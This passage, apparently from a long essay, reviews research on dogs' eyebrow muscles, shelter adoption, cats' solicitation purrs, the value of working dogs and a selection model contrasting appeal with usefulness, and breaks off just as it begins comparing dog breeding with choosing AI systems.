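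Fast fibres would suit both quick changes of expression and barking, which adult dogs do far more than adult wolves. Slow fibres would help a wolf hold its lips in position for a long howl. If dogs' facial muscles became faster because dogs bark, quick eyebrow movements could be a by-product. Burrows and colleagues themselves mention barking as a possible cause and acknowledge that their samples were small. Claudia Fugazza, an animal behaviour researcher who wasn't involved, told Inverse that it was too early to claim that the difference in fibres has anything to do with communication.

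### Raising a brow at someone, or just looking

If dogs use the brow raise as a signal, it should depend on whether anyone can see it. Kaminski, Hynds and colleagues (2017), in *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, tested this with 24 pet dogs. Each dog stood on a short lead, a metre from a woman who either faced it or turned her back. She held food where the dog could see it in half the trials and had empty hands in the rest. She stood still for two minutes and didn't respond to anything the dog did.

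The dogs raised their inner brows about twice as often when the experimenter was facing them, and they showed their tongues slightly more. Whether she was holding food made no detectable difference.

Kaminski and colleagues took this as evidence that dogs' expressions are more than involuntary displays of excitement, since food excites dogs but had no effect on their expressions. But the result doesn't look much like begging either, because a dog raising its brows to request food should have done so most when the woman was both facing it and holding some. The team also acknowledges that the dogs may just have had an inborn or learned response to seeing a face.

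Bremhorst and colleagues made a more basic comparison, between having a person present and having no one there. They trained 20 Labradors and one Labrador cross to wait at a window for food or a toy. In one version, a woman behind the window gave the dog a friendly look and handed over the reward. In the other, a machine delivered it. The researchers filmed dogs that were expecting a reward and dogs that could see one but not reach it.

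The dogs raised their brows more often in front of the machine than in front of the woman, by between 0.4 and 0.9 raises per three-second clip. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the brow raise were aimed at people.

To find out why, the team recorded eye movements in 95 of the clips. Coders logged 211 moments when a dog moved its eyes, raised its brows or did both. In 198 of these (94%), the dog moved its eyes with its brow raised. The brow rose as the eyes moved in 132 cases, and was already up and stayed tense in the other 66. In the remaining 13 moments, the brow rose by itself. The coders never saw a dog move its eyes with its brows relaxed.

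So a dog's brows mostly go up because its eyes are moving. That would explain the result with the machine, since a dog with no face to watch probably looks around more. It could also explain the 2017 result. The woman in that experiment was standing, so a dog had to look up to see her face and had less reason to when she turned her back. Bremhorst's experimenter sat with her head at about the same height as the machine's dispenser, which removed this difference.

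One weakness of the experiment is that every dog faced the machine first and the woman second, though the number of brow raises didn't change reliably over the clips within either part. Another is that the dogs weren't alone with the machine. Their owners sat behind them and the experimenter was behind a screen. Even so, the result went in the opposite direction to what the signalling hypothesis predicted, and brow raises were very strongly linked to eye movement.

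This is good evidence that dogs don't usually raise their brows in order to affect someone, but it is much weaker evidence about evolution. Large eyes don't get larger when someone walks in, but they can still become more common if people feed animals that have them. Similarly, a brow that rises whenever a dog looks up could win over the person the dog is looking at, whatever caused the movement.

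### A minute at the fence

The fairest comparison of dogs' and wolves' faces comes from the Wolf Science Center, where the two are raised similarly. For *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour*, Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025) filmed 11 wolves and 11 dogs there as a woman crouched at the fence and greeted them for a minute. She could talk to the animal as she normally would, but not touch it. Each animal met two women on each of two days. One was a trainer who had raised it or worked closely with it for years, and the other was someone it merely knew. The women wore a camera on a chest harness so the researchers could also analyse the animals' faces.

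The dogs kept their inner brows raised for longer than the wolves did. This supports the 2019 finding with animals of similar upbringing. But the dogs also spent more time looking at the women, and if brows move with the eyes, that could account for some or all of the difference. The groups also barely overlapped in age (the wolves were seven to 14 years old and the dogs one to nine), and a statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

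The rest of the face differed little between dogs and wolves. Of 12 movements of the eyes, nose and mouth, the only other one that differed was the raising of the upper lip, and only marginally. The ears differed much more. Wolves held theirs forward for longer, while dogs more often turned them outwards or lowered them. In earlier studies, forward ears were associated with attention and confidence, and turned or lowered ears with uncertainty, stress or submission.

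The centre's dogs all had floppy ears, which alone might have produced this difference. The team therefore gave the same test to pet dogs with upright ears. The seven that completed it didn't differ significantly from the floppy-eared dogs in ear or brow movements. The sample was too small to rule out some effect of ear shape, but ear shape probably isn't the main explanation.

Capitain and colleagues think the dogs may have been more submissive and conflicted than the wolves, which would fit the idea that domestication made dogs more deferential. Someone watching only the brows might have seen affection or an appeal for help in a dog whose ears suggest it may have been unsure of itself.

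The women also made more facial movements towards the dogs than towards the wolves, made them more intensely, and smiled at the dogs for longer. The coder who analysed their faces didn't know which species they were greeting. The women didn't show more negative expressions to the wolves, so they were warmer to the dogs rather than hostile to the wolves. The difference in smiling came mainly from the women who knew the animals less well. The trainers smiled at both species for about the same time and showed the wolves a wider range of expressions.

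These women worked with both species and had instructions to treat them alike. They may have been responding to the dogs, which came closer, wagged their tails more and looked at them more. Or the women may have started out warmer and the dogs responded to that, either during the test or over a lifetime of slightly friendlier treatment. Capitain and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't analyse who moved first.

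That uncertainty affects other comparisons of wolves and dogs too. People who raise both "the same way" may still smile more at the dogs, so some of the differences that researchers attribute to domestication could come from how people treat the animals. The size of this effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from just eight women, but an experiment in which someone greeted both species with the same rehearsed expression could measure it.

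### Expressive but harder to read

Hobkirk and Twiss found that wolves' faces conveyed their emotions better than dogs' faces did, the opposite of what we might expect if people had bred dogs for clear facial communication. They filmed ten captive wolves and 64 rescue dogs during social encounters and in response to sounds and objects, collecting 559 clips of wolves and 753 of dogs. Hobkirk judged from the context and the animal's behaviour which of nine emotional states each clip showed, such as fear, curiosity or friendliness. They then tested how well a statistical program could identify the state from the facial movements alone.

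The program agreed with her judgement for 71% of the wolf clips and 65% of the dog clips. The overall gap is small, but some of the program's mistakes with dogs were serious. It correctly identified only 6% of the clips of frightened dogs and labelled about half of them friendly. It did not confuse positive and negative states in this way for wolves.

Hobkirk and Twiss blame the features that people have bred into dogs. Floppy ears move less visibly, hanging lips hide the mouth, and a short muzzle leaves less room for the muscles around it. Dogs with floppy or semi-floppy ears accounted for 84% of the errors. But floppy ears are common, so this figure is harder to interpret without the share of such dogs among the correct answers.

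Other features of the study call for caution. The same person labelled the emotions and coded the faces, although seven other observers checked a sample of her emotion labels and mostly agreed. This kind of program also tends to be biased towards the most common states in its data, which makes a rare state look harder to recognise. The program analysed a list of movements, so its errors don't show how often a person would make the same mistakes. A person can also hear the dog, and the dogs vocalised in 40% of clips, compared with 25% for the wolves.

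Still, the study distinguishes how strongly a face affects people from how accurately it informs them, which the phrase "expressive eyes" conflates. A face can do the first without the second, as when someone finds a frightened dog's face sweet and reaches out to stroke it without realizing the dog is afraid.

### Faces like babies'

Why would a raised brow appeal to anyone? The main proposal is that it makes a dog look more like a baby. Large eyes in relation to the face are typical of human infants, and adults tend to find infants with such features cuter and feel more motivated to look after them. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, cite experiments in which people also preferred infant-like features in dogs, cats and teddy bears. ("Paedomorphic" means keeping juvenile features in adulthood.)

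The brow movement may also appeal to people for other reasons. People raise the inner ends of their brows when they are sad, so a dog that does so may look as if it needs comforting. The movement can also expose more of the white of the eye, and Kaminski's 2019 paper describes an experiment in which children and adults preferred stuffed animals with visible whites. People also raise their eyebrows to emphasise what they are saying, so a dog that does so may seem to be taking part in a conversation. All of these explanations could be true, and none of the studies here distinguishes between them.

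Choosing the cuter of two pictures requires no commitment, so Waller and colleagues looked at adoptions to see whether people would act on the preference. They filmed 29 dogs, all bull breeds or bull-breed crosses, in four British shelters. An experimenter walked up to each dog's kennel, held out a hand and stood there for two minutes. The researchers counted the dog's facial movements and later recorded how many days it had waited for a home. They excluded two dogs that had waited unusually long, 82 and 87 days, leaving 27.

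Dogs that raised their inner brows more often left sooner (a correlation of −0.50). The team then fitted a curve to the data:

*days in the shelter = 114 × (number of brow raises)^(−0.515)*

By this formula, a dog that raised its brows five times in two minutes would wait about 50 days, compared with about 35 days for ten raises and 28 days for 15. Each doubling of brow raises cuts the wait by 30%. The curve accounted for 39% of the variation in waiting times, which would be a remarkable effect for such a small movement.

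The result is probably too good to be true. The team tested 12 characteristics of the dogs, and with that many tests, something will often look significant by chance. The usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, which the brow raise misses with a p-value of 0.008. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that no result would survive the correction, and they call their findings exploratory. They also chose the curve after looking at the data, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. And they excluded two dogs for having waited a long time, even though waiting time was what they were trying to predict. If those two dogs raised their brows often, leaving them out made the link look stronger than it was.

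Even if dogs that raised their brows more really were adopted sooner, the brows might not be the reason. Dogs that spent more time at the front of the kennel also tended to leave sooner. Given what Bremhorst's team found, a dog that kept looking up at visitors would raise its brows a lot, and adopters might have liked a dog that looked at them. The researchers filmed each dog with an experimenter rather than its adopters, so they can't tell what the adopters saw.

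Other shelter studies give some support to this explanation. *Behaviors of Shelter Dogs During Harnessing and Leash Walks* (2025) describes a study by Protopopova and colleagues in which only three of 41 kennel behaviours predicted how long a dog stayed, when about two would be expected to do so by chance. One of the three was facing away from the front of the kennel, which was associated with a longer stay. In a study by Mesarcova and colleagues, a dog's age and size affected how long it stayed, but staff ratings of its behaviour did not.

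Surprisingly, dogs in Waller's sample that wagged their tails more waited longer to be adopted. Waller and colleagues suggest that adopters may care more about a baby-like face than about real signs of temperament, and that brow raises may be no guide to whether a dog will make a good pet. This possibility is important, but they didn't measure how any of the dogs turned out as pets, and the tail-wagging result is statistically weaker than the brow result.

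### From a home to a litter

Waller and colleagues used adoption speed as a stand-in for selection over evolutionary time. They chose shelters over kennels because pedigree breeders select for so many particular traits that a general liking for baby-like faces might not show up. Shelters are a sensible place to study what ordinary people like, but evolution depends on how many offspring dogs have, which adoption speed doesn't measure.

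Kaminski and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that adoption could drive selection today only if the adopted dogs go on to breed. Shelters commonly neuter dogs, so many adopted dogs can't breed, however well they are cared for. The shelter study also compared dogs that found homes sooner with dogs that found them later. Leaving three weeks earlier is good for a dog, but the comparison doesn't show any effect on survival.

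If people preferred certain faces in early dogs, that would have affected which pups they kept, which animals they fed scraps and which ones they drove off. Those decisions could have mattered more than adoption does now, because a dog without food or protection may have died. But people probably also cared whether a dog bit their children or barked at strangers, and its brows may have mattered very little by comparison.

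Dogs have had enough time for even weak selection to change their brows. Suppose a gene variant for more mobile brows gave an animal a 1% advantage in surviving offspring. In the simplest mathematical model of selection, the variant would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 900 generations, or less than 3,000 years if a generation lasts three years. Dogs have had at least five times that long, so a preference too slight for anyone to notice could have been enough. But the same calculation works for any trait with a 1% advantage, including better eyesight or a louder bark, so it shows only that selection on the brow was possible.

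To show that it happened, researchers would need the same evidence about inheritance and breeding success as for gazing, and free-ranging dogs would again be the best ones to study. Even then, a positive result would only describe dogs today. The muscle may have reached its present form long ago for some other reason.

### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict | What would test it further |
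|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a brow muscle that wolves lack | Mostly true, though wolves have remnants of it and the evidence comes from four animals | Dissecting wolves from Europe and Asia, and more huskies |
| The muscle is new in dogs | Almost certainly false, though dogs may have rebuilt or strengthened an old muscle | Comparing the muscle in village dogs, dingoes and foxes bred for tameness |
| Dogs use it to communicate with people | Unsupported as a deliberate signal, since the brow nearly always moves with the eyes | Filming dogs with and without an audience while their eyes make the same movements |
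| People respond to it with care | Plausible, because people like infant-like faces, but the direct evidence is one small, exploratory study | Showing adopters videos of the same dog, edited so that only the brows differ |
| That care gave expressive dogs more offspring | Untested | Following free-ranging dogs and using DNA to count their surviving pups |

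## Usefulness or care: what selection for appeal breeds

If people gave better care to dogs with mobile eyebrows, dogs may have become more appealing without getting better at any work people wanted done. People may keep a dog because it helps them or because it makes them want to look after it, and it is hard to tell which from the fact that they keep it.

### Judging an animal by its results

One test is whether people would still keep the animal if they judged it only by results. An assessor who has never met it could read a record of what it did for its owner in a year, what its food and vet's bills cost, and how much time it took. She could then compare it with the alternatives, including another animal, a machine and nothing at all. If she would keep it, its usefulness is enough to explain why the owner does. If she wouldn't but the owner would, the explanation is often care elicitation,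 although it could also be habit or a sense of duty towards an old animal.

A competent guide dog easily passes a test of usefulness. The assessor can count journeys completed and accidents avoided without knowing whether the owner is fond of the dog. A dog that led its owner into traffic would fail, however charming it was.

With a livestock guardian, the answer depends on the dog. McKellar, Kreplins and Fleming (2023), in *Chicken’s best friend*, put GPS collars on two Maremmas, an Italian guardian breed, at an Australian egg farm. The dogs had grown up among chickens and shared a paddock with 450 hens, but the farmer let them roam two or three nights a week. On those nights, 96.1% of their recorded positions were close to the farmhouse and only 0.09% were near the hens.

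The dogs may still have protected the hens. Foxes had killed 35 hens in a single night in the year before the dogs came, and the farmer reported no losses in the year after. He had also bought two alpacas as guards, so it is unclear which animals deserve the credit. McKellar and colleagues found no sign that the dogs' absence put the hens at greater risk. They also surveyed 59 poultry producers, who believed strongly in guardian dogs, although about half of them still had trouble with predators. These producers might have lost more birds without dogs, but farmers are asleep at night and can't easily check.

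The assessor should count comfort as a result, even though a lap dog does no work in the usual sense. If a widower sleeps better after getting a small dog, the dog is useful to him. But it is difficult to measure that comfort separately from his liking for the dog. Asking how much he loves it won't do, because an owner can fully love a dog that keeps him awake and ruins the carpet. Comparing his sleep before and after he got the dog would be better.

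A village dog may have no owner to make the decision. In poorer rural areas, free-ranging dogs live on waste around the houses, including human faeces, according to *Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore*. Such a dog costs its neighbours almost nothing to feed, clears up some waste and may bark at strangers, but it can also carry rabies. An assessor might decide that a village would be better off with fewer dogs, but the dogs would probably stay, because they only need people to tolerate them.

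### The purr that gets a cat fed

The test also works on a single trait. In 2009, Karen McComb of the University of Sussex and her colleagues described a purr that some cats use when they want food. The team recorded ten cats, and Isegoria's *Hungry cats mimic a baby's cry* (2009) reports that 50 listeners found the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant than the cats' other purrs. The food-seeking purrs had an extra peak between 220 and 520 hertz, which overlaps the 300 to 600 hertz range of babies' cries. When the team removed this cry-like peak from the recordings, the purrs sounded less urgent, which is good evidence that the peak made them sound urgent.

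This purr does little for the owner. It signals that the cat is hungry, perhaps at five in the morning, with a sound she would rather not hear. An automatic feeder could dispense the food without waking her. So the purr is a much better example of eliciting care than of being useful, even if she enjoys the cat's company.

University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* suggests that the solicitation purr exploits people's innate tendency to nurture their young. That is plausible, but many other sounds share the purr's frequencies, including much of human speech, and the listeners only rated recordings. It is also unclear whether the purr evolved for this purpose. Why Evolution Is True's *A cat’s “solicitation purr” contains a cry* (2015) proposes studying kittens hand-raised from birth, which could not have learned the purr from their mothers, but they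 might still learn it from their owners. McComb told Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* that people probably accept this purr more readily than loud meowing, which tends to get a cat thrown out. An owner who tolerates the purr but not the meowing is training her cat to purr, even if she doesn't intend to.

### One trait, two ends

Some traits both help people and elicit care. *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample* (Chira, Kirby and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of working dogs in the unsolvable task, in which assistance dogs and water rescue dogs often looked back at the person in the room. An assistance dog may look back to check on its handler as part of its job, and a pet that gives the same look at the dinner table gets food.

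The same look could be a handicap in other work. Dogs trained to follow a person's scent were the most persistent in the task and worked independently, as their job requires. In another study, dogs that lived outside as watchdogs or for other work solved a problem better than closely attached family dogs. Jobs differ even among dogs that assist people, since guide dogs look back less than pets do. How far looking at people is useful or elicits care therefore depends on what people need the dog to do.

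### Cuckoos, beetles and pets

Two writers have argued that pets live mainly by eliciting care. The psychologist John Archer (1997), in *Reigning cats and dogs*, asks why people spend so much money and affection on another species, when close attachments in nature are mostly between relatives, mates or partners that help each other. A relationship between two species can benefit both (*mutualism*), benefit one without harming the other (*commensalism*) or benefit one while harming the other (*social parasitism*). Archer puts pets in the last group. The science writer Stephen Budiansky agreed in a book published in 2000. An extract in PBS's *The Truth About Dogs* describes most dogs, even thousands of years ago, as "biological freeloaders".

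Budiansky compares dogs to cuckoos. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes the host's own young out. The host parents keep feeding it because they respond to a big, open mouth. Archer also mentions the cuckoo but thinks a closer parallel is a small beetle that lives in ant colonies. It copies the touch and smell signals that ants use with each other, so the ants accept it and look after it. The beetle does seem the better comparison, since dogs don't displace their owners' children. In both cases, the response normally serves the host well and goes wrong only because a simple cue can trigger it.

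Archer argues that the cues for people are a large forehead, big eyes and chubby cheeks. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, proposed in 1943 that these features make adults behave like parents. Puppies and kittens trigger this response too. An experiment described in Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets* gives the premise some support. Students who saw cute baby animals then did a delicate task with tweezers faster and more skilfully, as if ready to handle something fragile. The experiment shows that baby animals affect people, but it doesn't show that adult dogs do, or that the effect leads anyone to feed a dog for 12 years.

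The response could also exist without any manipulation by pets. Stewart-Williams, in *In Case You Missed It…*, explains people's love of baby animals as a spillover from psychological mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. A baby porcupine can benefit from this spillover even though people have never affected porcupine evolution. As evidence that dogs changed in ways that exploit the spillover, Archer points out that popular family breeds look and behave more like young wolves than guard dogs do. But people may have bred them to be like that, in which case people themselves produced the traits that exploit them.

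A baby face starts the relationship, but according to Archer's *Why do people love their pets* (1997), affection and the owner's imagination keep it going. Owners credit their pets with human-like thoughts, and may find them more satisfying than people because they seem to love unconditionally. *Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) accepts that parental urges help people become attached to animals, but argues that these urges can't explain why pet-keeping varies so much between societies. Dog breeds in the United States also rise and fall in popularity as fashions do. People's response to big eyes can't have changed that quickly, so much of the care a dog receives depends on what other people are buying.

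The weakest premise is the one about cost. Archer argues that money, time and affection spent on pets could have gone to children or other relatives. Budiansky, in *The Truth About Dogs*, estimated that Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on food for some 55 million dogs, $7 billion on vets and $1 billion on the consequences of bites. That comes to roughly $240 a dog, a real expense but far less than a child costs. Showing that dogs are parasites in Archer's sense would require evidence that people raise fewer children because they keep dogs. Stewart-Williams notes that American spending on pets has risen as births have fallen, but people who have no children for other reasons may be more likely to get a dog. Archer expects the cost to matter most where resources are scarce, but in many of those places dogs live largely on waste.

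Finally, dogs and cats have multiplied, which shows that they have benefited from people but not that people have been harmed. Wheat and chickens have also multiplied, because people eat them, so a large population is not evidence of parasitism. Nobody has shown, however, that pet owners leave more descendants than other people. *Pets in the Family* describes pets as even more puzzling than adoption, because an adopted child may later help to support the family.

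The word "parasite" makes the argument sound more damaging than it is. Archer's definition in The Independent's *Pets may be after more than affection* (1997) requires only that one species manipulates another "to obtain a benefit". Because it doesn't require harm, it would count a sheepdog that begs for a biscuit after a day's herding as a parasite. Archer does discuss harm, but measures it in descendants. People who use contraception also have fewer descendants, and are often very glad to, so a dog could reduce its owner's number of grandchildren and still be one of the best things in her life.

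### What working dogs contribute

Budiansky accepts that guide dogs, herding dogs and sporting dogs are worth keeping for their work, but says these jobs came late and involve very few dogs. Chira and colleagues looked for evidence of dogs' work in written accounts of 124 societies. Among the 108 with enough information, 81 used dogs for hunting and 55 used them as watchdogs. Only six used dogs for none of the five main jobs, which also included herding, guarding herds and carrying loads. Working dogs are therefore common across human cultures, but this doesn't tell us how many individual dogs work, because a society counts as using hunting dogs even if most of its dogs do no work.

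In *Hunting with Dogs in Nicaragua*, Koster (2008) measured what dogs contribute to hunting among the Mayangna and Miskito, two rainforest peoples. The dogs spread out and bark when they find an animal, which often hides in a burrow or hollow trunk. The hunters follow the barking, block the exits and kill the animal with machetes or lances.

Each hunter brought in 1.04 kg of game per hour with dogs, 1.33 kg with a rifle, and 2.39 kg with both. The advantage of using both came almost entirely from tapirs, which can weigh 300 kg. Without the trips on which hunters killed a tapir, the figures were 0.90, 1.03 and 1.03 kg. Even with the tapirs included, the three methods did not differ significantly, so a dog was about as good as a rifle. A dog was also much cheaper, since the most anyone had paid for one was about $24, while a second-hand rifle could cost more than $150.

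The dogs helped mainly by finding game. Hunters with dogs came across agoutis, a kind of large rodent, about nine times as often as hunters without them (0.346 versus 0.038 times an hour). But the dogs also took up a lot of time. Nobody could reliably call them off a chase, even after an animal that people don't eat. Killing an agouti took 28.5 minutes on average with dogs, compared with 5.8 minutes for hunters with guns in Bolivia.

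Koster thinks these results support the idea that people domesticated dogs for hunting. If anything, his comparison understates how useful dogs would have been to Ice Age hunters, who had no rifles. A better comparison would be with people who hunted with lances and no dogs, and dogs would probably do well in it. But Koster also warns that dogs' value varies from place to place. They work well in this forest because much of the prey hides where a hunter can reach it. *Patterns associated with hunting with dogs in a semiarid region* reports that hunters in northeastern Brazil think dogs can triple their catch, though this wasn't measured.

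The evidence on guarding is thinner. *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* found only five studies of guarding dogs that met its standards, and four of them suggested that dogs made sheep safer. The dogs in one of those four weren't guardian breeds and probably helped by alerting people to lions, leopards and hyenas. Budiansky complains that watchdogs bark at everything and then sleep through a burglary, but he admits that nobody had studied how useful they are. A dog that alerts people only some of the time can still be worth having if it costs little to keep.

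*Effects of shepherds and dogs on livestock depredation by leopards* reached a less favourable conclusion about dogs in northeastern Iran. Leopards killed more animals per attack when dogs were absent, but most losses happened when dogs were present. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many flocks had dogs. If nearly all did, most losses would happen with dogs present even if the dogs were very effective.

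For pets that do no work, the main benefits would be comfort and health. In an interview in Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets* (2018), John Bradshaw, a pioneer in the study of human-animal relations, says that contact with pets reduces stress if the pet is behaving properly. He doesn't think people keep pets because pets help them live longer. Archer found only minor benefits for health and well-being. Comparisons of owners with other people may also overstate the benefits, because people who are already healthy may be more likely to get a dog. Lap dogs are therefore more likely to pass the test on comfort than on health, and a badly behaved one may fail on both.

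No single label fits all these relationships. In a book extract published by Powell's Books, the biologist Raymond Coppinger calls the relationship between a working dog and its owner mutual, but says that pet dogs sometimes act "like parasites on people". He also doubts that people are always good for dogs.

### Do useful dogs get better care?

Selection can favour usefulness only if the more useful dogs leave more surviving pups, perhaps because people take better care of them.

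Hunting in the Nicaraguan villages depends heavily on dogs. According to NSF's *Older Is Better for Hunting Dogs*, dogs helped catch about 85% of the mammals people brought home. Koster and Tankersley (2012), in *Heterogeneity of hunting ability and nutritional status among domestic dogs*, asked villagers to rank the dogs and found that they largely agreed on which were the best hunters. But chemical analysis of the dogs' hair gave little evidence that the best hunters ate better. Owners let the poor hunters lounge around the house and almost never took them into the forest. Some of those dogs would fail the results test unless they were useful as watchdogs.

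Hunting skill may still have helped dogs survive. Koster told NSF that the poor hunters seemed to have more mange, perhaps because owners were less willing to buy medicine for them. Older dogs were also better hunters, either from experience or because the unskilled ones had died young. But hunting is dangerous, and about half of the adult dogs died each year, mostly from snakebites and jaguar attacks. A dog left at home because it hunts badly avoids many of those risks. Nobody has counted the pups of good and bad hunters there, so being useful may shorten a dog's life without bringing it more offspring.

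Chira and colleagues found that societies treated dogs better where dogs had more jobs. Herding clearly raised the odds of good care, while hunting and guarding had almost no effect. The team counted training as a form of care, along with feeding, grooming and letting dogs sleep indoors. Herding dogs need training, so this definition of care may explain some of the link with herding. Societies with watchdogs were less likely to mistreat dogs, and those with hunting dogs were more likely to treat them as persons, for example by naming or mourning them. Care and mistreatment often occurred together, in 32 of the 77 societies with full information.

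### How much breeding people have controlled

Pedigree breeders choose which dogs mate, but most dogs have never had a pedigree breeder.

Figures for free-roaming dogs vary partly because researchers count different things. Research Matters reports that 70 to 80% of the world's roughly 900 million dogs are free-ranging. *Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* cites a conservative total of 700 million dogs and says most have owners. Both can be right, because in much of the world a dog can have an owner and still roam the streets. Such an owner may feed a female and protect her pups without controlling which male fathers them.

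In *Mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs and its consequences for dog evolution*, Car, Adavoudi and colleagues (2025) used DNA to work out family trees for dogs that mated freely: 196 from Morocco, 44 from Italy and 286 from around Chornobyl in Ukraine. Wolves usually live in packs with one breeding pair, but in all three places both male and female dogs had pups with several partners. In Morocco, seven of the 24 litters with at least two tested pups had more than one father.

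The dogs didn't mate at random either. Some pairs had several litters together, which random mating would rarely produce. In Morocco, dogs that spent more time near other dogs had more pups. This suggests dogs prefer familiar partners, although mating and raising pups also bring dogs together. The most successful males tended to be large, but the team didn't have enough data to test whether size helped.

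Car and colleagues argue that wolves could have moved to this mating system without anyone breeding them. A wolf pair hunts to feed its pups, but around a camp with regular scraps, a mother could manage with less help from the father. Males would then gain more by mating with several females. Australian dingoes fit this account, since they hunt wild prey and mostly live in pairs. The change might also have helped domestication, because a male with a useful new trait could spread it through many litters. If this account is right, dogs may already have been mating with several partners by the time people first tried to breed them.

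This is a reasonable account of how it could have happened, but the mating habits of living dogs don't show when the change happened. The Chornobyl dogs descend partly from pets abandoned after the nuclear disaster, and they mate with several partners too. Free-roaming dogs may therefore behave this way whether or not people ever controlled their ancestors' breeding.

The study also allows for substantial selection by people. In Morocco, about 61% of adult females and 74% of adult males had no detected pups. Some of their pups may have been missed in sampling, but a minority of the dogs probably produced most of the next generation. All three populations depended on food that people gave them or threw away. A female that was good at getting people to feed her might have raised more pups, even though nobody chose her mate. Car and colleagues related the number of pups to dogs' ties with each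 other, not to how people treated the dogs, so they can't say whether this happened.

Even working dogs don't always come from controlled breeding. Koster saw little or no managed breeding among the Nicaraguan hunting dogs. Coutinho-Lima, Dreger and colleagues compared DNA from 304 livestock guarding dogs with DNA from other dogs and found that guardians had interbred with free-ranging dogs. They conclude that keeping guardians apart from other dogs is not the main reason their skills have survived. Shepherds may instead have kept the most promising pups and raised them among sheep. For most dogs, people have probably had more influence over which lived than over which mated.

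### A model of selection for appeal

A small model shows what might happen if people favour the dogs they like best. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it. Suppose a dog's appeal is

*A = aU + bC + e*

*U* is the dog's heritable usefulness, the part it can pass on to its pups, and *C* is its heritable ability to elicit care. The weights *a* and *b* show how much each affects people's liking for the dog. Everything else that affects their liking goes into *e*, including the dog's upbringing and the owner's mood. In the model, *e* is unrelated to *U* and *C*, and pups don't inherit it.

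People then breed from the dogs with the most appeal. After one generation, average usefulness changes by

*change in U = i × Cov(U, A) / SD(A)*

The *intensity of selection*, *i*, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in appeal. It is about 1.4 if people breed from the most appealing fifth. *SD(A)* is the standard deviation of appeal, which measures how much dogs differ in it. *Cov(U, A)* is the covariance of usefulness and appeal, which is positive if more useful dogs tend to be more appealing and negative if they tend to be less appealing. The formula for *C* is the same, with *C* in place of *U*.

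Let *a* and *b* both be 1, and let the variances of *U*, *C* and *e* be 1, 4 and 4. If *U* and *C* are unrelated, the variance of appeal is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 3. The covariance with appeal is 1 for usefulness and 4 for care elicitation. Usefulness therefore rises by 1.4 × 1/3 = 0.47, and care elicitation by 1.4 × 4/3 = 1.87.

These numbers come from the chosen parents, whose appeal is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 points above average. Usefulness accounts for 0.47 of those points, care elicitation for 1.87, and upbringing, luck and other factors the pups don't inherit for another 1.87. People got the appealing dogs they wanted, but only a ninth of the parents' extra appeal came from being more useful.

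Care elicitation rises more because the example assumes that dogs vary more in it. With equal variances and equal weights, both traits would rise by the same amount. Whether dogs do vary more in care elicitation is unknown. There is better reason to suspect that usefulness often gets a low weight, because people see a dog's face every day but may never see what it does at night.

Suppose the dogs best at eliciting care tend to be less useful. This could happen with Maremmas, for example, because a guardian strongly attached to people may spend its nights at the farmhouse. If the covariance between *U* and *C* is −1.5, the covariance of usefulness with appeal is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the standard deviation of appeal drops to about 2.45. Usefulness then falls by 0.29 while care elicitation rises by 1.43.

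So usefulness can decline even though people prefer more useful dogs when all else is equal. Biologists call this a *correlated response*, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait linked to it. In this example, usefulness declines only if the two traits conflict fairly strongly. With equal weights, the covariance must be below −1, which corresponds to a correlation below −0.5. A covariance of −1.5 corresponds to a correlation of −0.75, but even then usefulness would rise by 0.29 if people gave it twice the weight. For assistance dogs, the two traits might support each other, and selection for appeal would then improve both.

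The formula has no term for the breeder's intention. A man who wants better guard dogs and a man who just enjoys having dogs around will get the same pups, on average, if they choose the same parents. Intention matters only if it changes that choice, for example because the first man stays up at night to see which dogs respond to a fox. The formula therefore applies to both methodical and unconscious selection, as Darwin called them. It also works without a breeder, if *i* describes how strongly food and protection from people affect which dogs raise pups.

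### Testing the work directly

The man who stays up at night measures usefulness instead of going by how much he likes each dog. Suppose his test gives each dog a score equal to *U* plus random error with a variance of 3. Only a quarter of the score's variance then comes from heritable usefulness, so it is quite a poor measure. The table compares breeding from the top fifth on this score with breeding from the top fifth on appeal.

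| How people choose parents | Covariance of U and C | Change in U | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0 | +0.47 | +1.87 |
| Appeal | +1.5 | +1.01 | +2.22 |
| Appeal | −1.5 | −0.29 | +1.43 |
| Test score | 0 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Test score | −1.5 | +0.70 | −1.05 |
| Appeal plus test score | −1.5 | +0.23 | +0.47 |

Selecting on even this poor test raises usefulness by 0.70, whether or not useful dogs are worse at eliciting care. If they are, selecting on the test score alone also makes dogs worse at eliciting care. Some breeders wouldn't mind, but a family that wants both a guard dog and a companion might. Selecting on the sum of the test score and appeal would then let both traits rise, though each more slowly than if it were selected for alone.

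Selecting dogs by a test improves only what the test measures and whatever is linked to that. If the man ran his trials in daylight while standing beside the dogs, he might favour those that guard well when watched, and he would miss the Maremmas' nights at the farmhouse. For a companion dog, he would have to measure the owner's comfort rather than affection. Testing is also slow, whereas anyone can decide in a minute which pup they like best. The Nicaraguan villagers agree on which dogs hunt well, so they already have most of the information they would need. But they don't seem to feed those dogs any better, and they rarely, if ever, choose which dogs mate.

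## Whether the breeding of friendly dogs predicts friendly AI

People kept the friendlier descendants of wolves and ended up with mostly friendly animals. Some writers on AI find this encouraging because developers also choose which AI systems to keep. How encouraging it should be depends partly on what developers do to a system before choosing it.

### Training a model and choosing one

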